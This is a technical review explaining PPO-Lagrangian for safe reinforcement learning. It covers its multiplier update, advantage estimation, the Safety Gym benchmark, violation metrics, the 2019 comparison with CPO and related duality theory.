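# PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for safe reinforcement learning: why it competes and how implementation choices change its violations

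## The constrained problem and how PPO-Lagrangian works

PPO-Lagrangian is an algorithm for safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each step, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm, such as the time a robot spends in contact with things it should avoid, to stay below a limit that a designer sets. PPO-Lagrangian trains the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, and adds a penalty for harm. The weight of that penalty rises while measured harm is over the limit and falls while it is under.

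OpenAI included PPO-Lagrangian among the baselines for its Safety Gym benchmark in 2019, and researchers have compared new methods with it ever since. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) called the Lagrangian approach "a workhorse baseline" and tried to fix its main fault, that its policies often violate the constraint during training. How the algorithm works helps explain why such a simple method competes with more elaborate ones and why its violations depend so much on the implementation.

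### Rewards, costs and a limit

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent at work. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, and a reward function. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function, separate from the reward, and a cost limit d. The agent's policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward in an episode under that policy and J_C(π) the expected total cost, the episodic cost. The problem is then

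maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the field's standard formulation. In their experiments, they summed reward and cost over fixed-length episodes without discounting. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but they combined all kinds of unsafe contact into a single cost.

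Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward and running an ordinary algorithm can produce unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly, and the designer, having set the fine at the start, cannot correct it later. In the constrained version, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

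Ray and colleagues raise two objections to a fixed penalty. First, nobody can compute before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may leave an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a penalty that produces a safe final policy takes no account of safety during training. The correct penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. As Stooke and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct penalty ten times larger, so a value that works on one task is a poor guide to the right value for another.

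The designer still has to define the cost. Ray and colleagues addressed the criticism that a badly written cost function produces an unsafe agent, just as a badly written reward function does. They replied that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjectured that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward does, but their experiments do not test this.

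To turn the constrained problem into one that gradient methods can handle, Lagrangian methods introduce a multiplier λ, a non-negative number that weighs cost against reward:

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ, λ) = J_R(π_θ) − λ(J_C(π_θ) − d),

where θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. The inner minimization does the enforcing. Take a policy with an episodic cost of 60 under a limit of 25. The bracket equals 35, each extra unit of λ lowers L by another 35, and there is no floor, so the policy is worthless to the outer maximization however much reward it earns. For a policy with a cost of 20 the bracket is −5, any positive λ would raise L, and the minimum lies at λ = 0, where L is just the reward. The best policy under this double optimization is therefore the best policy that respects the limit.

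In practice nobody carries out the inner minimization to the end. The algorithm alternates small steps: up the gradient of L in θ, down the gradient of L in λ. Since the derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), a downward step of size η, cut off at zero, gives the multiplier update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η is the multiplier learning rate, which Stooke and colleagues write as K_I. The limit d does not appear in the gradient in θ because λd does not depend on the policy. The limit therefore influences the policy only through λ, so how fast and how smoothly λ changes affects how well the policy stays within the limit.

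### Policy gradients, critics and clipping

What remains is the step in θ, and here PPO-Lagrangian borrows nearly everything from PPO. The policy is a neural network. Policy gradient methods let it act, record what happened, and then shift its parameters so that actions that turned out well become more probable. The gradient estimate is an average over recorded steps t of

∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) × A_t,

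where the first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t, and A_t is a score for that action.

We could score each action by the episode's total reward, but that score would be very noisy because it would credit or blame the action for everything that happened before and after it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* why the advantage is a better choice. Let V(s) be the expected future reward from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the expected future reward if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It is positive for an action better than the policy's average in that state and negative for a worse one, so the gradient raises the probability of better actions and lowers that of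 worse ones. Using the advantage also gives the gradient estimate nearly the lowest possible variance.

Nobody knows V exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. With a critic in hand one can score an action after a single step by the residual

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

that is, by the reward that arrived plus the predicted value of the new state, minus the predicted value of the old one. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the residuals of later steps with falling weights:

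A_t = δ_t + (γκ)δ_{t+1} + (γκ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1 (originally written λ, which constrained reinforcement learning uses for the multiplier). With κ = 0, only the first residual counts, which keeps the noise low, but all the critic's errors carry over into the policy. With κ = 1, all the critic's predictions except the first cancel, which leaves the discounted reward from step t onward minus V(s_t). Errors in the critic then cause no bias, but the estimate is noisy. Intermediate values trade bias against noise. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page of SafePO, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95.

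PPO itself deals with a different problem. Experience is expensive, and one would like to take many gradient steps on each batch, yet the batch describes the policy that collected it and grows stale as the parameters move. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the plain objective often lead to destructively large changes. Their remedy uses the probability ratio p_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t), which is 1 before the first step, and maximizes the average of

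min( p_t A_t , clip(p_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

where clip holds the ratio within the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, from 0.8 to 1.2 in the usual setting.

Suppose an action has an advantage of +1. The objective grows with the action's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the second term stays at 1.2 and is the minimum, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective. If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped 0.7, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up. For an action with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability ends at a ratio of 0.8, while at 1.3 the full gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not prevent them. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues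 measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The negative average is largely due to one task, the half cheetah.

### One epoch of training

An epoch of PPO-Lagrangian begins like one of PPO. The program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the state, action, reward and cost at each step. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps for their two simpler robots, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The average total cost per episode is an estimate of J_C.

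Say this average is 60, the limit d is 25, the multiplier stands at 0.5, and its learning rate η is 0.01. The update gives

λ = 0.5 + 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.85.

The published code of OmniSafe, another open-source library, updates the multiplier before the policy, and the general procedure of Stooke and colleagues uses the same order. The text of OmniSafe's documentation page, *Lagrangian Methods*, puts the multiplier update last, but the list of function calls on that page matches the code. If the multiplier were updated last, the policy step in this epoch would still use 0.5 and the penalty would lag by one batch.

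The algorithm next computes two advantages for every recorded action. The reward critic supplies a reward advantage A_r. A separate cost critic, trained in the same way on costs, supplies a cost advantage A_c, an estimate of how much more future cost the action brings than the policy's average action in that state. Some earlier work instead trained a single critic on reward minus λ times cost. Stooke and colleagues used separate critics because λ may change rapidly. A critic that had learned the combined value at λ = 0.5 would be wrong as soon as λ became 0.85, whereas separate reward and cost predictions stay valid for any λ.

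The program then combines the two scores into one:

A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).

For an action with A_r = 1 and A_c = 1.5, perhaps a short cut through a danger zone, this one multiplier update reverses the sign of the combined advantage. At the old multiplier it would have been (1 − 0.75) / 1.5, or about +0.17, and training would have made the short cut more likely. At the new one it is (1 − 1.275) / 1.85, or about −0.15, so training makes the short cut less likely. In general, training makes an action with a positive reward advantage more likely only while A_c is less than A_r / λ, so the limit on A_c per unit of A_r has fallen from 2 to about 1.18.

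Dividing by 1 + λ rescales the combined advantage without changing its sign. Without this division, the policy gradient would grow with λ, and Stooke and colleagues warn that a large multiplier can then change the parameters so much in one update that learning becomes unstable. The division also makes the weights on reward and cost sum to one, so raising λ adds weight to cost and takes it away from reward. The reward and cost weights are 0.67 and 0.33 at λ = 0.5, 0.54 and 0.46 at λ = 0.85, and 0.1 and 0.9 at λ = 9.

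Finally, the combined advantage replaces A_t in the clipped objective, the optimizer makes several passes over the batch, and both critics train on their prediction errors. In one of several variants, Stooke and colleagues clipped reward and cost separately. The program then discards the batch and starts the next epoch. Ray and colleagues see discarding past data as a basic limitation, because an algorithm that neither stores old experience nor has a model of its environment must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

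If the average cost falls to 45 in the second epoch, the multiplier still rises, to 0.85 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.05. It starts to fall only when cost drops below 25, and by then it may have overshot the value that would hold cost steady. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past excesses, which causes the method's well-known oscillations. η and the starting value determine how quickly the total builds up. According to OmniSafe's documentation, large values of either can leave the agent with little reward, and small values can leave it violating the constraint.

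The update to the multiplier λ uses the undiscounted cost of the whole 1,000-step episode, while the cost advantage typically comes from discounted estimates. Discounting by γ effectively removes consequences much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The policy gradient therefore gives little weight to a cost that arrives 400 steps after the action that caused it, even though that cost counts in full towards the λ update. As a result, λ can rise because of excess cost that is barely reflected in the advantages of the actions that caused it.

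### The Safety Gym tasks

Most of the evidence about PPO-Lagrangian comes from Safety Gym and suites descended from it. Each environment puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena. The Point robot moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The Car robot has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them to turn or go straight. The Doggo robot has four legs with three controls on each, and it must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

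The robot performs one of three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked spot, and a new spot appears each time it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is currently highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into a target area. All three tasks give a small reward for progress at each step and a larger one for completion. The *Goal* description in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor suite, defines the progress reward as proportional to the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step, so moving away earns a negative reward.

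The robot should avoid hazards, which are circles on the ground that it can enter, as well as fragile blocks called vases, solid pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also counts as unsafe. Level 0 has none of these dangers and is used to test ordinary reinforcement learning. Level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. In Goal, for example, level 1 has eight hazards and one vase that carries no cost, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases that carry a cost. Three robots, three tasks and the two constrained levels make 18 benchmark environments. The simulator changes the layout at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot memorize a safe route. It must steer using coarse distance readings, and hazards often lie between the robot and its goal.

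The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other, so touching two vases at once still gives a cost of 1. Since every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the episodic cost is the number of unsafe steps out of 1,000, and the limit of 25 set by Ray and colleagues permits unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps on average. A robot that stays in one hazard for 25 steps gets the same episodic cost as one that passes through 25 hazards for one step each. Penalizing one long intrusion more than many short ones, or a hard collision more than a soft one, would require a different cost function.

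### Measuring violations

Researchers measure violations in several ways, and an algorithm can do well on one measure and poorly on another. The simplest measure is the final episodic cost, which is the trained policy's average cost per episode. It doesn't include violations that occurred during training.

To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of environment steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a run that meets the limit exactly on average has a cost rate of 0.025. They chose this measure because a lower rate directly means that fewer unsafe things happened, and because it allows runs of different lengths to be compared. The comparison is imperfect, since a long run can average out high costs from early in training.

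Stooke and colleagues had a stricter aim, that every policy along the way should respect the limit, and they measured cumulative violation. For each epoch one takes the amount by which episodic cost exceeds d, counts zero if it does not, and sums over the run:

cumulative violation = Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

With a cost limit of 25, two runs can have the same cost rate but different cumulative violations. Suppose each run lasts ten epochs. Run A has an episodic cost of exactly 25 in every epoch, while run B alternates between 50 and 0. Both average 25 per episode, so both have a cost rate of 0.025. Run A has a cumulative violation of 0. Run B exceeds the limit by 25 in five epochs, for a total of 125, which its zero-cost epochs do not reduce. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of the cost rate and agreed that the oscillating run is less desirable. Final episodic cost is also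 unreliable here. If run B ends on a zero-cost epoch, it reports a final cost of 0 and appears safer than run A, but one epoch earlier it would have reported 50.

Cumulative violation has drawbacks too. It is the same for a run at a steady cost of 24 as for a run at a steady cost of 0, although the first put the robot in danger 24 times in every thousand steps. It also grows with the number of epochs, so totals from runs with different batch sizes or lengths are not directly comparable. Noise alone adds to it as well, because a policy whose true expected cost is exactly 25 will measure above 25 in roughly half its epochs, and the epochs below 25 do not offset them.

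All these measures are based on averages over episodes, and the constraint J_C ≤ d does very little to control the cost of the worst single episode. Suppose d = 25 and a policy finishes 29 out of 30 episodes without any unsafe contact, but gets stuck in a hazard for 750 steps in the other. Its expected cost is 750 / 30 = 25, exactly at the limit and the same as that of a policy that spends 25 steps in contact in every episode. Because costs are never negative, the constraint does limit how often severe episodes can occur. With d = 25, at most 5% of episodes can cost 500 or more. But it doesn't limit how severe those episodes are, and in Safety Gym the only cap is the length of the episode.

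Other kinds of constraint address this. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, which limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, and constraints on the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst tenth of episodes, the policy that occasionally gets stuck averages a cost of 250 and the steady one 25. Standard PPO-Lagrangian computes neither quantity. It updates its multiplier λ using only the mean cost, and J_C − d is zero for both policies, so λ does not change.

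## The 2019 Safety Gym comparison

PPO-Lagrangian owes much of its standing as a baseline to the experiments that Ray and colleagues published with Safety Gym. They compared five algorithms. PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), ignore cost. PPO clips the probability ratio between the new and old policies, while TRPO caps their average KL divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a learned multiplier to PPO and TRPO. The fifth algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), is a form of TRPO that enforces the cost limit inside every update. Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) and reported that it kept to its constraints better than a Lagrangian method did, but Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods did this better than CPO in Safety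 Gym.

### Design and scoring

Ray and colleagues trained every algorithm on all 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds for each and a cost limit of 25. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 333 epochs, and Doggo for 100 million steps in batches of 60,000, or about 1,667 epochs.

Returns and costs differ so much between environments that raw averages would mean little, so Ray and colleagues divided each score by unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment. Normalized return is the final return divided by PPO's final return, and normalized cost rate is the cost rate divided by PPO's. Normalized violation is the amount by which final episodic cost exceeds the limit of 25, or zero if it does not, divided by the amount by which PPO's cost exceeds 25. For example, if PPO ends at an episodic cost of 125, which is 100 over the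 limit, a normalized violation of 0.026 corresponds to a cost of 27.6, and one of 0.593 to a cost of 84.3.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" sets a rule for ranking agents. Any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that satisfies it, whatever its return. If two agents both satisfy it, one dominates the other when it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. When the rule is applied to averages, an agent satisfies the constraint only if its average violation is zero, or close enough to zero that noise could explain the difference.

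These are the averages over all 18 environments at the end of training:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

### A small violation and a small return

Both Lagrangian methods end with close to zero violation. Some of the remaining violation may be noise, which inflates this measure as it does cumulative violation. CPO removes only about 40% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, so under the ranking rule it ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite its much higher return.

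So PPO-Lagrangian is competitive in a narrow sense. It comes near the limit, which CPO does not, but it keeps only 24% of the return that PPO earns without a constraint. Some loss is unavoidable, since the unconstrained agents earn part of their return by driving through hazards. How much is unavoidable the experiments cannot settle, because nobody knows the best return that a policy within the limit could reach. The results for each robot give a partial answer:

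| Algorithm | Point return | Point violation | Car return | Car violation | Doggo return | Doggo violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 1.158 | 0.909 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

On the Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian achieves a return of 0.565 with a smaller violation than PPO-Lagrangian, which achieves 0.348. PPO-Lagrangian therefore missed at least 38% of the return available within the limit, for reasons unrelated to safety. TRPO-Lagrangian also has a marginally lower cost rate there (0.274 against 0.278), so it dominates under the paper's rule. On the Car robot, the two are nearly equal. Over all 18 environments, neither dominates, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian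 has the lower cost rate.

Much of TRPO-Lagrangian's lead on Point may come from the underlying optimizer rather than from how it handles cost. Unconstrained TRPO has a return of 1.436 there, against 1.0 for PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian keeps about 39% of its unconstrained version's return on Point, and PPO-Lagrangian keeps about 35%. On Car the order reverses, with 32% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 37% for PPO-Lagrangian. These are rough ratios of averages, but they suggest that the multiplier reduces both methods' returns by a similar proportion. The PPO in this comparison follows Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code, which relies on early stopping instead of other regularizers common in PPO implementations. A different PPO implementation might have given different numbers.

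PPO-Lagrangian fails on Doggo. Its average return is 0.0, so the robot made no net progress on its tasks, while unconstrained PPO learned to walk and scored well. Ray and colleagues concluded that none of the constrained algorithms they tried could reliably learn safe locomotion. Yet PPO-Lagrangian's violation on Doggo is only 0.021, and by the ranking rule it beats CPO, which learned to move but ended with more excess cost than unconstrained PPO. A robot that hardly moves can easily stay within a limit on unsafe contact. Doggo makes up a third of the environments, so a third of the results behind PPO-Lagrangian's good average violation come from robots that made no net progress.

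Returns are also lower where hazards are denser. PPO-Lagrangian's return falls from 0.354 on the nine level 1 environments to 0.126 on the nine level 2 environments, and TRPO-Lagrangian's falls from 0.509 to 0.153. CPO's normalized violation falls from 0.757 to 0.428, but this does not mean that CPO was safer at level 2, because unconstrained PPO incurs far more cost there, which increases the denominator of the score and makes the same excess cost look smaller.

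PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate of 0.245 cannot be compared directly with the target of 0.025 because it is expressed as a fraction of PPO's cost rate. If PPO's rate is 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.0245, just inside the target. If PPO's rate is 0.2, PPO-Lagrangian's is 0.049, nearly double the target. Even a run that exactly meets the target is in contact with something it should avoid for 250,000 of 10 million steps, or 2.5 million of Doggo's 100 million. For lower cost rates, Ray and colleagues looked to methods with a memory or a learned model of the environment, since learners with neither must keep encountering unsafe events.

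### How CPO computes its penalty

CPO also puts a weight on cost, but it works the weight out from scratch at each update. Achiam and colleagues begin with a batch from the current policy and estimate four things from it: the gradient g of the return, the gradient b of the episodic cost, the current gap c = J_C − d, and a matrix H that describes how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change. If x is the change in parameters, CPO solves

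maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The first constraint requires the predicted cost after the step to be at or below the limit. The second keeps the step within a trust region of size δ. When a solution exists, it has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − νb),

where μ sets the length of the step and ν is the penalty on cost, CPO's counterpart of λ. If the cost constraint binds,

ν = (μc + gᵀH⁻¹b) / (bᵀH⁻¹b).

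CPO computes the penalty from the current batch alone and does not carry it over to the next epoch. The penalty is large when cost is far over the limit or when the direction that raises return also raises cost. If no step within the trust region would bring the predicted cost down to the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes the step that lowers predicted cost fastest.

The weak point is CPO's prediction of the new policy's cost. The true cost depends on the states the new policy will visit, and no data on those exist yet. CPO therefore uses a surrogate that scores the new policy's actions in the states the old policy visited. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, such surrogates match the true objective and cost in value and gradient at the current policy, so they are accurate for small steps. But a robot that learns to turn more sharply may reach parts of the arena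 where the old policy seldom went. CPO also replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation, whose slope it estimates from a finite batch. A final check shortens the step until the surrogate cost is within the limit, but it uses the same surrogate and batch, so it cannot catch an error in the surrogate itself.

As a simplified example, suppose the cost limit is 25 and the true cost after every CPO update is 20 higher than predicted. Starting at 25, CPO takes a step predicted to keep the cost there, but the cost rises to 45. In the next epoch, it measures 45 and takes a step predicted to reduce the cost by 20, but the cost stays at 45. As long as the prediction error stays the same, the cost remains 20 above the limit, even though CPO measures it every epoch. If the trust region is too small to allow a predicted reduction of 20, the cost rises further.

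If cost stayed at 45, PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, would raise its multiplier by 0.2 every epoch with η = 0.01, and would keep raising it until measured cost fell to the limit. Its advantage estimates may be as biased as CPO's surrogate, but a growing weight on cost can compensate for a persistent bias. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam identifies this accumulation with integral control, a standard engineering technique.

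CPO does come with a theoretical guarantee, but it is too loose to rule any of this out. If π_k is the current policy and π_{k+1} the next, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where J_C is here a discounted total and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage under the old policy's estimates. They used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the second term about 5,600ε. With costs of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 200 in any case. For a limit of 10, the bound therefore says something only when ε is below about 0.03. It also assumes an exact solution of the surrogate problem, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

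Ray and colleagues infer that approximation error caused CPO's failure in Safety Gym, and they word the claim as an inference. Achiam explains the reasoning more fully. In the experiments, the surrogate cost stayed within the limit but the true cost did not, so he surmises that the surrogate is the source of the gap. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't show whether the gap came from large steps, small batches, poor cost critics or something else. Neither account reports the obvious test, which is to run CPO with a smaller trust region or larger batches. Nor did anyone run a version of CPO that accumulates past violations, which would show whether the Lagrangian methods succeed because their multiplier does this.

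### The contradiction with the 2017 result

OpenAI called the Safety Gym findings preliminary and described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Joshua Achiam was first author of the CPO paper, which reported the previous result, and one of two equal first authors of the 2019 study, so he and his co-authors are unlikely to have favoured the Lagrangian methods on purpose.

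Achiam and colleagues had compared CPO with primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method with the same multiplier update as PPO-Lagrangian but TRPO-style policy steps. PDO's closest match in the 2019 study is therefore TRPO-Lagrangian. The tasks were Circle, in which a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay within a narrower strip, and Gather, in which it collects apples and avoids bombs. They ran 5 seeds with a simple point robot and 10 with a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. CPO brought cost to the limit quickly and held it there, while PDO overshot or overcorrected. With the ant in Circle, PDO was close to the limit until the robot learned to run at about iteration 350, when cost spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

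However, PDO usually satisfied the constraint by the end of training. The Lagrangian methods of 2019 also ended near the limit, so the two studies agree on the final policies of Lagrangian methods but differ on CPO. Ray and colleagues inferred that the Safety Gym environments are harder than the ones CPO had been tested on before. This is plausible because the strip in Circle never moves, whereas Safety Gym rearranges the hazards in every episode.

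CPO had also changed. In most of the 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues trained an extra network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability to the cost. This gives earlier warning and, because it can only increase the cost, a margin of safety. Ray and colleagues left the predictor out. In the 2017 ablation, CPO came close to satisfying the constraint without the predictor, and adding it made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. That error was small on those tasks but large in Safety Gym, and nobody knows how much of it the predictor would have removed there.

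In the 2017 comparison, PDO also had the predictor, so neither method gained an unfair advantage. However, the learning curves for CPO and PDO mostly show the enlarged cost that both were constraining, not the true cost. The GAE parameter κ for cost advantages may also matter. Achiam and colleagues had to set it below 1 for the ant and the humanoid, because otherwise CPO overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues do not report the value they used.

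*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)*, a 2024 paper on detecting faults, still repeats the older claim that CPO generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual methods, citing the 2017 paper. The claim fairly describes the evidence from Circle and Gather, but it is wrong for Safety Gym.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The comparison used only three seeds per environment. That gives 54 runs for each algorithm, 18 of them on each robot, but the tables give no measure of spread. The difference in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is large on every robot and at both levels, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference between PPO-Lagrangian (0.026) and TRPO-Lagrangian (0.018) is too small to rank the two methods with confidence.

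A study's averages depend on which environments it uses. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six for researchers with little computing power. Four use Point, one uses Car and one uses Doggo, and only one of the six is at level 2. On this set, PPO-Lagrangian does better at the tasks and somewhat worse at keeping to the limit than on the full benchmark, with a return of 0.38 instead of 0.24 and a violation of 0.056 instead of 0.026. CPO's return on the six is 1.021, slightly above unconstrained PPO's.

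Tuning is the more serious problem. Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand for each class of algorithm, aiming for reasonable performance, and warned that the results do not show the best that any class can do. They do not say how much effort they spent tuning each class. Insufficient tuning could explain part of CPO's excess cost and part of PPO-Lagrangian's lost return.

The multiplier's settings matter most for PPO-Lagrangian. The paper doesn't give the multiplier's learning rate or starting value, though OpenAI released the code. The experiments don't vary either setting, although the 2017 work had already shown that both matter. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for PDO and reported results only for 0.01, which had done better. They normally started the multiplier at 0. When they started it at 1,000 with the point robot, PDO satisfied the constraint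 but could lose much of its return. PPO-Lagrangian's 24% of unconstrained return is therefore the result for one pair of settings that the paper doesn't report. The return could be low because the task is hard to do safely or because the multiplier rose too fast.

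## What theory predicts about the multiplier during training

Proofs about Lagrangian methods show that a correct value of λ exists and that suitable updates approach it, but they do not bound how far policies can exceed the cost limit during training. The multiplier update is still simple enough that one can calculate how its learning rate and starting value should affect violations.

### Why a correct multiplier exists

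Let P* be the highest return of any policy that respects the limit, and let D(λ) be the maximum of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) over all policies for a fixed λ ≥ 0. A policy within the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term cannot reduce its score, and D(λ) is never below P*. The minimum of D over all λ ≥ 0 is therefore an upper bound on P*. In non-convex problems this minimum is often greater than P*, and then even the best λ gives a value that is too high.

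Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly inside the limit. In Safety Gym, a robot that stands still away from all hazards would normally meet the second condition, called Slater's condition. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Return and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and averaging the frequencies of any two policies gives the frequencies of another policy. The problem is non-convex in the policy but is a linear program in the frequencies, so it has no duality gap.

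The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy to within an error ε in every state, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which equals 100ε when γ = 0.99. They concede that most networks in use cannot do this, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, such a policy cannot choose evenly between swerving left and right around an obstacle without sometimes driving straight at it.

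According to *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the theorem makes constrained problems no harder than ordinary ones, apart from the "relatively simple task of finding optimal dual variables", here λ. But the right λ does not always determine the right policy. Suppose a robot can drive fast, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or cautiously, with a return of 4 and a cost of 0, and the limit is 25. The best solution mixes the two equally, for a return of 7 and a cost of 25. The correct multiplier is 0.12, but at that value both policies and every mixture of them score 7 on the Lagrangian. Below 0.12 the fast policy scores highest, and above it the cautious one does.

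With η = 0.01, an algorithm that always picks the highest-scoring policy alternates indefinitely between the fast and cautious policies. Starting at λ = 0, it chooses the fast policy, measures a cost of 50 and raises λ to 0.25. It then chooses the cautious policy, measures a cost of 0 and lowers λ back to 0. The average cost is exactly 25, as the theory predicts, but every second policy has twice the permitted cost.

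### Proofs that need a slow multiplier

Paternain and colleagues also prove that a version of the Lagrangian method converges. It starts at λ = 0, trains a policy to near-optimality for that λ, updates λ once, and repeats. Since cost carries no weight at λ = 0, the first policy is fully trained without the constraint and behaves in the way the constraint is meant to prevent.

The number of multiplier updates needed is at most (λ_0 − λ*)² / (2ηε′), where λ_0 is the multiplier's starting value, λ* is its correct value and ε′ is a chosen tolerance in units of return. For λ_0 = 0, λ* = 2, η = 0.01 and ε′ = 1, the limit is 200 updates, each with its own round of policy training. The result is still approximate, and part of the remaining error is ηB/2, where B is roughly the square of the largest possible violation. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, B is about 10,000 and this part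 of the error is about 50. Reducing it to 1 requires η = 0.0002, which raises the limit to 10,000 updates.

Training a policy to near-optimality before every multiplier update takes a lot of computation, so practical algorithms alternate small updates to the policy and the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues replaced the full policy training with a single gradient step in a small grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge. The gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge.

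Proofs for alternating updates usually rely on a difference in speed. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analyzed such a method with multiscale stochastic approximation, the theory of coupled updates that run at different speeds. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the condition explicitly for their algorithm, RCPO. If η_k is the multiplier's step size at update k and α_k the policy's, they require

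Σ η_k = Σ α_k = ∞, Σ (η_k² + α_k²) < ∞, and η_k / α_k → 0.

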